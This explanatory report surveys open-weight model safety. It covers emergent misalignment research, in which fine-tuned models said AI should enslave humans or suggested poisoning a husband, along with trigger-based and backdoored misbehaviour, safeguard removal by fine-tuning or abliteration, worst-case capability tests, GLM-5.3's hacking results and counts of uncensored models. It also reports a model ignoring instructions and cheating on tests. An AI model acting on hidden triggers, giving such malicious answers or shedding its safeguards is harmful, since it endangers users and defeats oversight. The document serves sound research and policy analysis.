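Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, made that model by accident while studying whether models can describe their own tendencies, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts. A model they had fine-tuned on risky choices described its approach as "bold", although its training data contained no such description. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw that the example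 did not point out. When asked to rate itself, the model gave the security of its code 15 out of 100 and its own alignment 40.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples that contained only code, and the resulting model gave harmful answers to innocuous questions. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it replied that AI should enslave humans. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers called the effect **emergent misalignment** because the training examples contained only code. They first reported it in February 2025, and Nature published the study in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the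 original GPT-4o, and to a larger set 5.9 per cent of the time.

Betley's team trained one control group of models on secure code for the same requests. They trained another on the same insecure code, but in reply to users who explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither group became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause misalignment. The effect seems to have depended on the assistant giving insecure code to users who had not asked for it, without warning them. Betley's team also tested models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests, which gave malicious answers to innocuous questions much less often than the model trained on insecure code.

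The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in GPT-4o, and the small GPT-4o mini did not show it unless the researchers asked for code. It also appeared in open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Training on sequences of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, produced it too.

Other researchers have since reproduced this effect many times. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set produced more misalignment than the insecure code did, and correct answers in the same fields produced none. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The team also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score that rewarded wrong answers and had no example answers to copy.

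Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the code experiment on four models, two of them newer and open-weight. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
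| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

All four models scored much worse after fine-tuning on insecure code. But fine-tuning on secure code also lowered both Qwen models' scores, so part of their drop probably comes from fine-tuning itself.

### Why narrow training spreads

In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by all sorts of characters, including villains, and the leading explanation is that the bad training strengthens this villainous behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after such training using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many separate features, each active on a recognisable kind of text. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.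 Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced such answers.

On this account, the misalignment spreads as a side effect of an efficient update. Strengthening one villainous feature lowers the loss quickly because it makes all 6,000 bad answers more probable at once. The same feature also affects replies about husbands and dinner parties, and nothing in the training data penalises that. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules but found no convincing case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned.

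*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such persona features in four open-weight models back to web documents, which repeatedly featured stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. Training a model to answer like a villain therefore seems to matter more than training it on stories about villains.

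*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes the effect to an erosion of earlier safety training. That fits the secure-code results for Qwen, but it can't fully explain the effect. Wang and colleagues trained the helpful-only GPT-4o on the same wrong advice, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, even though it had no refusal training to erode.

Costa and Vicente think the bad training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had each model answer 30 moral questions on a scale from 0 to 5 while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19 per cent of its answers originally, 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. Its answers also became less consistent when the researchers repeated a question. The bad training may both cause this damage and strengthen the villain feature.

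### Doubts about the effect

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the method. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single rate varies with the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and can reflect lost ability rather than changed behaviour. In *Position* (2026), models trained on odd but harmless preferences, one set aesthetic and one scatological, gave misaligned answers in 5.88 and 4.52 per cent of their coherent replies respectively. An earlier study had found 4.01 per cent after training on deliberately bad code. Rates that low are therefore poor evidence that malice in the training data has spread. Higher rates are harder to dismiss, such as those in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), where a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, gave misaligned answers less than 5 per cent of the time before training on wrong advice and more than 40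 per cent afterwards.

Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, in Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI*, called the method sound but doubted the finding's practical importance. He said harmless fine-tuning practically never causes emergent misalignment, and bad actors can already train a model to misbehave however they like, so the effect gives them no new dangerous capability. I would add that most of these tests consist of single answers to chat questions, and a model that recommends murder in one reply out of five but is pleasant in the other four shows little sign of following a plan.

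The effect is also easy to reverse, at least in the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

### Misbehaviour behind a trigger

A model may pass a safety test only because the test did not include the cue that triggers its misaligned behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When fish dishes made up 20 per cent of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

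The same pattern appeared with code. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful chat passed the usual test almost perfectly, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for them in the format of a Python program. The effect also appeared in one of the original controls, in which models learned insecure code for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the question had a similar classroom framing, though GPT-4o models hardly did so. Further training on 10,000 benign examples reduced GPT-4o's rate with the programming cue to 0.41 per cent, still about ten times its rate without the cue.

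One of the cues tested closely resembles two of the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler. It produced especially high rates of misalignment in GPT-4.1 models with a particular kind of insecure-code training. It did not have this effect on the unaltered GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code. The same line in a system prompt can therefore be harmless with one set of weights and harmful with another, though these results don't show what happened inside Grok.

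Dubiński and colleagues' triggers were mostly by-products of training. A trigger that an attacker plants on purpose is called a **backdoor**. In their 2023 study, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests as usual unless the request contained three particular words. The share of replies with the worst harm score rose from 4.2 per cent without the words, close to the original model's 1.8 per cent, to 63.3 per cent with them. A safety test that used the standard 330 requests without the trigger words would therefore have found little wrong.

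This creates a risk for people who download open-weight models in good faith. Several people, often in different countries, may modify or republish a model before a business installs it. One might fine-tune the original, another compress the result, and a third upload it under a new name. Casper and colleagues point out that any of them can introduce a backdoor, and that a long chain makes it hard to establish who did. Besides unlocking answers to harmful requests, a trigger could also make a programming assistant write insecure code only for one company.

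Searching for the trigger by trial and error is close to hopeless. There are about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ ways to choose three words in order from a vocabulary of 50,000, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about four years to try them all. Real triggers may be easier to find, because Dubiński and colleagues' models often reacted to phrases that merely resembled the training context. Looking inside the model may work better, because Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, before their ordinary tests picked up any misalignment. One advantage of open weights is that anyone who has both an altered model and its original can try to compare their internal activity in this way. But a buyer checking a stranger's model usually would not know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, as Wang and colleagues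 did.

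## What can a model do once its safeguards are gone?

The help that a model gives without its refusals is worth only as much as its knowledge and skill. Researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI put willingness and knowledge into one number. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, defined a model's effective dangerous capability as

$$E = A \times C,$$

where $A$ is the model's accuracy on questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, and $C$ is the share of dangerous requests that it complies with. The safety gap is the increase in $E$ when someone removes the safeguards:

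$$G = A_{\text{after}}\,C_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}\,C_{\text{before}}.$$

In an invented example, a model answers 70 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5 per cent of dangerous requests, so $E = 0.70 \times 0.05 = 0.035$. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 95 per cent without changing accuracy, $E$ rises to $0.70 \times 0.95 = 0.665$, which is 19 times as high, and the gap is 0.63.

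Dombrowski and colleagues measured accuracy and compliance separately, which kept refusals from being counted as ignorance. For accuracy, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models rarely refuse these questions because they are mostly harmless, and the researchers counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer. For compliance, they compiled 1,111 openly dangerous requests and had another model judge the replies.

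### The gap in larger models

The table shows the biology results for Meta's Llama 3 models before and after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. The last two columns are calculated by multiplying values from the other columns.

| Weights (billions) | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | $E$, before → after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
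| 3 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

The gap is about twice as large in the biggest model as in the smallest. It dips at 70 billion weights because that model already complied with 18 per cent of the requests when Meta released it, which left fewer refusals to remove. With its safeguards intact, the 405-billion-weight model looks about as safe as the smallest one, although it contains far more knowledge, so someone who tested only the released versions would miss the difference.

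Larger models knew more, but fine-tuning also made them more compliant than smaller ones, so part of the growth comes from the method. When the researchers instead suppressed the refusal direction, the 8-billion-weight model complied with 98 per cent of requests and its $E$ reached 0.73, higher than the largest model's 0.65 after fine-tuning. They were unable to suppress the refusal direction in the largest model, so 0.65 probably understates its gap.

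A model can have a small gap because it had hardly any safeguards to begin with. The smallest of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models complied with 74 per cent of the biology requests as released, and fine-tuning it on the harmful examples lowered its $E$ from 0.38 to 0.23. $E$ after removal is the figure to use for judging danger, since the gap measures only how misleading a test of the released model would be.

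That figure is rough. A model that knew nothing but complied with every request would score 0.25, because it would get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Picking the right answer out of four is also easier than producing it unprompted, and a person who wants to do serious harm needs a long series of right answers, in order, and someone to notice when a step has failed. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that $E$ may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones used to measure accuracy. They know of no test with realistic dangerous questions and expert answers, and publishing one would itself be a security risk.

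### How much ability removal costs

Removing a model's refusals reduces its knowledge very little. Accuracy in the table barely changes, which is consistent with the small losses Arditi and colleagues measured on general knowledge and mathematics.

The quality of written answers can fall more. Dombrowski and colleagues had a model grade replies to 100 trivia questions. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.58 for the 1-billion-weight Llama, from 0.93 to 0.70 for the 8-billion-weight model, and only from 0.97 to 0.92 for the largest model. Suppressing the refusal direction changed the score of every Llama model they tried by 0.02 or less.

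Carelessly fine-tuning a small model to remove its safeguards may produce an assistant that complies with harmful requests but is noticeably less capable. A large model, or one modified with a gentler method, loses almost no capability, so developers cannot count on this damage to deter people from removing safeguards.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an outsider could make the model. Its researchers trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker far stronger than the hobbyist with ten examples and twenty cents. This attacker has technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and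 could retrain a model like gpt-oss but not build one from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0 per cent, and with mild adjustment the model kept its score on a test of graduate-level science. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and taught it to use a web browser better. For hacking, they had it practise on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text.

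The biology training improved the model's performance, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On a set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the altered model scored above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half before pretraining, but this had no substantial effect on the model's abilities.

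Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with a no-refusal version of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which it thinks a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four in-house tests and lower on the other three. The two models scored about the same on four more tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio.

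In hacking, by contrast, the researchers gained nothing by removing refusals, because the original gpt-oss had never refused the tests. Extra practice at hacking produced at most a slight improvement, within the margin of error. On five simulated computer networks, neither the altered model nor o3 completed a single attack without hints. The model failed mostly for reasons that had little to do with security, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early.

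#### The decision to release

OpenAI's own summary, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, confirms that these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025. The argument for release rested on the comparison with o3 and on **marginal risk**, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. On most of the biology tests, at least one open model from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba already matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model would add at most a small amount of biological capability.

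OpenAI's method probably overstated the added danger, because the rival models were not given the same malicious training. It may also have understated the total danger, because the training data was small, the tools were basic, and nobody tried restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. The company was also assessing a product it wanted to release. Still, the study was a clear improvement on ordinary practice. A month earlier, Dombrowski and colleagues had found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models with the safeguards removed.

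Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that small marginal risks can add up, so they recommend looking at absolute risk as well. Suppose every new open model scores three points above the best existing one, and every developer decides that three points are too few to matter. After ten releases, the score has risen by 30 points without anyone approving a large increase.

The reassuring result applies to a 2025 model compared with o3. OpenAI's researchers warned at the time that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at the same rate.

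### GLM-5.3 and hacking in 2026

Within about a year, an open model could complete simulated attacks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. The company released the weights in August, after a two-week delay for safety work.

To attack a program, an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an **exploit**, code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner does not want. An attack often needs several exploits in sequence. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from the spring of 2026, became the standard for comparison because it could find flaws, write exploits and combine them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes its exploit-building as a step change over earlier models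 and one of the main reasons Anthropic gave only selected defenders access.

Z.ai, Anthropic and the security firm Irregular published comparable figures for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's own scores come from a news report by Baptista and Chen, and Anthropic's come from Fasano and colleagues. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, which required a model to plan and carry out a series of dependent steps.

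| Tester | Measure | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Finding known flaws | 84.5% | Claude Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | Turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Z.ai | Attack-building tasks finished in six hours | 130 | Claude Mythos 5: 247 |
| Anthropic | Working browser exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Irregular | Attack scenarios completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a test that was not identical |

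The difference between 50 and 56 exploits could easily be due to chance, so GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview were about equal on this test. Z.ai's figures look less impressive because Mythos 5 is a newer and stronger model. Both sets of results suggest that an open model had roughly caught up with the closed model from the spring, but not with those from the summer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar conclusion on 17 September, calling GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and putting it about four months behind the leading American systems.

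Baptista and Chen describe Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, as Claude Fable 5 with the cybersecurity protections removed.

#### The safeguards

In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards" and that this significantly increased what malicious hackers could do.

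Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it gains when a free rival looks reckless. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to open models in general, because Z.ai could not have forced people who download GLM-5.3 to keep any filters around it.

Other testers support much of the finding, however. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular tested the official, unaltered release and the model refused none of the 13 attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, had already rated the previous version's safeguards and security as mixed. It found that GLM-5.2 would help with exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. On 30 October, a government capability test by Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as able as its predecessor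 at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

GLM-5.3's compliance on Irregular's tasks was already 100 per cent, so its safety gap on them was zero under the FAR.AI formula. An attacker who wanted this kind of help did not need to retrain the model.

#### From simulations to real attacks

Irregular's test required linking multiple steps together. In the three scenarios that GLM-5.3 completed, it used a foothold in one application to reach services inside the network, coordinated work on several machines, and repaired its own scripts when they failed.

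Counting a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once is a generous standard, more so for some attacks than others. A criminal searching for flaws in a public program can run a model hundreds of times in private and use the one attempt that succeeds. On a live network, however, each failure may alert the defenders. Wallace and colleagues made this distinction for gpt-oss, which they estimated would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level ones.

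Memorisation may also inflate some scores. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that the firm examined. A model that has memorised the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this method does not work on a genuine flaw that was there from the start. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models. When the firm explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce memorised code, it repeatedly did so, which would make it an unreliable tool for criminals as well as for businesses.

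The same skills help defenders. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Defenders can download GLM-5.3 too, but they have to install a fix on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

### Biology in the laboratory

Hacking tests come fairly close to real hacking because both happen on a computer. A biology test on a computer leaves out the laboratory, where cells die, samples get contaminated and a written protocol never covers everything. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a randomised trial in which people did the physical work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

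Researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-six of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

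The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

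The AI group showed signs of a modest benefit. It did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent. Its members also tended to get further through each procedure before failing. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with AI slightly reducing the likelihood of success or more than doubling it.

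The trial had too few participants for tasks this difficult. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that a real doubling of the odds would have produced a significant result only about 36 per cent of the time, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that AI had no effect.

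The result does make a very large effect unlikely. The models of mid-2025 did not turn untrained people into competent virologists in eight weeks, even though models of that generation answered written biology questions about as well as experts or better. The altered gpt-oss, also tested in mid-2025, beat an expert baseline on written questions. Such scores are weak evidence of what a novice could achieve in a lab.

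The trial is much weaker evidence about skilled people, who could recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. The researchers also only switched off classifiers, which is a milder change than training a model to give the most dangerous help possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The work was easier than it would be for a real attacker in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. It was harder in others, because participants could not study at home and had only four hours of training in how to use AI.

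Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. Mistakes in analysing genetic sequences were one of the things that had held the AI group back. Newer tools already made fewer of these mistakes, and the researchers expected people to get better at using such tools.

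## How many uncensored models are in circulation, and what are they used for?

Anyone can upload an altered model without telling its original developer, so researchers estimate how many are in circulation by searching the sites that host models. Two detailed studies of Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, each reported a total of about 12,000, but they counted different things. The number of distinct models that someone has deliberately altered to remove refusals is well below either total.

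### Two ways of counting

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a study for the security firm 10a Labs, examined uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched Hugging Face for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese, and reviewed everything published by 15 prolific uploaders. Of the 17,727 candidates, GPT-5 labelled 3,471 as original uncensored models, 8,164 as compressed copies, 547 as merges (blends of two or more models) and 178 as malicious datasets, and rejected the remaining 30 per cent. No human checked these decisions, and the researchers did not measure GPT-5's error rate.

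*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies uncensored models by tracing what they were built from. Uploaders often describe their models poorly, but many name the model they started from or the data they used. The researchers linked 17,104 models to their parent models and training data, then trained a neural network on 2,436 models whose status they already knew. A model was likely to be labelled uncensored if its parent was uncensored or if someone had deleted the refusals from its training data. By July 2025, the method had labelled 11,598 models as uncensored.

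Lin and colleagues call a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, whatever the reason. Their list therefore includes the original Mistral-7B, which Mistral published in 2023 without safety training. Garcia and colleagues count a model as an original only if someone deliberately changed its safety behaviour.

Both totals are mostly copies. Of Lin and colleagues' 11,598 models, 8,647 are compressed versions, which leaves about 2,950. That is fairly close to the 3,471 originals in the other study, but the match is partly coincidence because the periods and definitions differ. Some of the "originals" may also be duplicates, since each is a repository (a folder of files under one uploader's name) and two repositories can hold the same weights.

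| Source | What it counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Language models without proper safeguards, including copies | To July 2025 | 11,598 |
| Garcia and colleagues | Originals with safety behaviour deliberately changed | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| Garcia and colleagues | Compressed copies of uncensored models | January 2024 to March 2026 | 8,164 |

The American radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration is the popular name for suppressing a model's refusal direction. The 6,000 probably include compressed copies, since Garcia and colleagues had found only 3,471 original uncensored models by early March, counting every method, and people were adding a few hundred a month.

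Uncensored models may still refuse some requests. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models on their list, and on average the models answered 69 per cent without a recognisable refusal, compared with 23 per cent for 22 censored models. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot test, the two altered models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of its requests.

### What automation did to the supply

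Removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how language models work internally until November 2025, when a free program automated the job. Garcia and colleagues found no models made with it in October and 132 in November, more than half of the original uncensored models uploaded that month. People uploaded about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the program came out, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of accounts that had published at least one rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

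The program may not explain the whole increase. In the first quarter of 2026 it accounted for 54 per cent of new originals. If that share held for the whole period after its release, people using other methods produced about 155 models a month, well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those models may also have been made with the program, because 21 per cent of originals carried no information about the method. Developers also kept releasing new models for people to alter.

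More models did not immediately lead to more applications. Garcia and colleagues also searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. People created about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. But growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the program existed, as a separate download service was making compressed models much easier to install. A single family of uncensored models powers 30 per cent of the applications, largely because that service offers it by default. Programmers seem to want one model that works and installs easily, so a thousand more uploads may make little difference to them.

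### Producers, redistributors and compression

The people who remove refusals from models and the people who distribute the resulting models are mostly different. Garcia and colleagues call them producers and redistributors, and found at least 1,000 of each on Hugging Face. Only 24 per cent of producers also redistribute, and 61 per cent have published just one uncensored model. Redistribution is far more concentrated, and three accounts are responsible for 52 per cent of the compressed copies. One of them takes requests from the public. Another converts models of every kind, and uncensored ones are a small part of the more than 26,000 it has published.

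Originals average about 2.4 copies each, but those from popular producers get many more. Other people have made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, more than nine each. Lin and colleagues also found copies of a third of their 11,598 models on at least one of five other hosting sites, mostly on two Chinese ones.

Redistributors mainly make models small enough for ordinary computers. A model's weights usually come as 16-bit numbers, which take up two bytes each. The most common kind of compression, **quantisation**, uses fewer bits for each weight. One simple version divides the weights into small groups, picks a step size $s$ for each group, and rounds every weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of $s$:

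$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s).$$

The file then needs only the whole number $\mathrm{round}(w/s)$ for each weight and one value of $s$ for each group. With a step of 0.02, for example, a weight of 0.0537 becomes 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, and the file stores the 3. Four bits are enough for 16 different whole numbers. The rounding makes the model slightly less accurate, but it saves a great deal of space:

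$$\text{size in gigabytes} \approx \frac{\text{billions of weights} \times \text{bits per weight}}{8}.$$

Stored at four bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights shrinks from 16 gigabytes to 4 and can run on a laptop. The largest Gemma 4 model shrinks from 62 gigabytes to about 16, small enough to run on a good gaming graphics card.

Compression does not restore refusals. In Lin and colleagues' tests, compressed models answered 68 per cent of harmful requests without refusing, compared with 72 per cent for the uncompressed originals.

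People who redistribute uncensored models compress and adapt them, as others do with ordinary models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied the whole of Hugging Face from 2020 to 2025 and found a fivefold rise in the use of quantisation, which compresses models. It describes the people who compress and adapt models as a new layer of intermediaries between developers and users.

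Small models with 3 to 8 billion weights make up 41 per cent of the uncensored entries in Garcia and colleagues' data. Many of the uncensored models in circulation are therefore far less capable than GLM-5.3 or the other large models that worry governments.

Chinese models were the starting point for 1 per cent of new uncensored uploads in early 2024 and 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and the share has since stayed between 43 and 51 per cent. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that by February 2026 Chinese models were the basis for 70 per cent of all new adaptations of leading open models, most of which had nothing to do with removing refusals. Chinese models are therefore, if anything, underrepresented among uncensored ones, and their growing share does not mean that people who remove refusals prefer them.

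### Downloads and users

Lin and colleagues report that 25 models on their list had more than a million downloads each, and that Mistral-7B had almost 20 million. The average was 15,461, which comes to about 179 million downloads in total, but only 8 per cent of the models had more than 10,000. Ten models account for nearly half of all downloads. Seven of those ten, three from Mistral and four older ones from EleutherAI, are the developers' original versions, with no refusals removed. Those seven had about 73 million downloads, or 40 per cent of the total.

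Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, including those from bots and from programs that fetch the same model every time they run a test. This inflates the figures most for small models. Longpre and colleagues used more precise records, which count each user at most once a day, and still found that old models had a disproportionate share of downloads because outdated software keeps loading them without using them. EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models, from 2021, are probably an example. The same caution applies to the 13 million downloads that the maker of one removal program reported to the Financial Times.

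Download counts can also understate how many people use uncensored models, and nobody knows the real number. A company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and Hugging Face doesn't count copies that people share elsewhere.

More than half of all models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads, according to Longpre and colleagues' figures. An upload is therefore weak evidence that anyone besides its maker wanted the model.

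### What people build with them

Uncensored models are offered for sexual content far more often than for hacking. Lin and colleagues searched the models' descriptions for their stated uses, and many models had more than one. Over 5,000 offered uncensored content in general, 3,446 offered role-play labelled "not safe for work", 2,411 offered sexual content and 413 offered offensive cybersecurity. The role-play is often erotic but can also have dark or self-harm themes. The pattern was similar among 52 websites confirmed to be running uncensored models, where 37 offered this kind of role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Nearly half of the sites were using models commercially in breach of the models' licences.

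The two studies differ sharply on the share of applications that are malicious. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on GitHub and classified 411 (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues found 229, and two security professionals who examined them judged most benign and 14 (6 per cent) malicious.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. Garcia and colleagues' malicious category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include much legal material. They classed the other 75 per cent as "ambiguous" and had no category for harmless applications. All 14 applications that Lin and colleagues classed as malicious offered "not safe for work" role-play or stories. One imitated Hitler and produced toxic speech, but many people would not call erotic role-play malicious when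 the characters and users are adults. Neither percentage measures use. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, an average of about seven each.

People have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Ordinary models sometimes decline questions about anatomy, security research or violence in fiction. Lin and colleagues found 390 models whose descriptions mentioned medical advice or anatomy. About 16 per cent of the applications that Garcia and colleagues studied are used to process documents. One company commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model and sells access to it alongside mainstream models.

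Legitimate and criminal uses are hardest to separate in security. According to the trade publication SC Media, another company rents out altered versions of open models, including GLM-5.3, for offensive cyber operations, attack exercises and testing AI agents. Its co-founder argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to keep up with them, while critics fear misuse. Customers don't need powerful computers of their own, which removes the main obstacle to using the largest altered models, but the company can monitor its customers.

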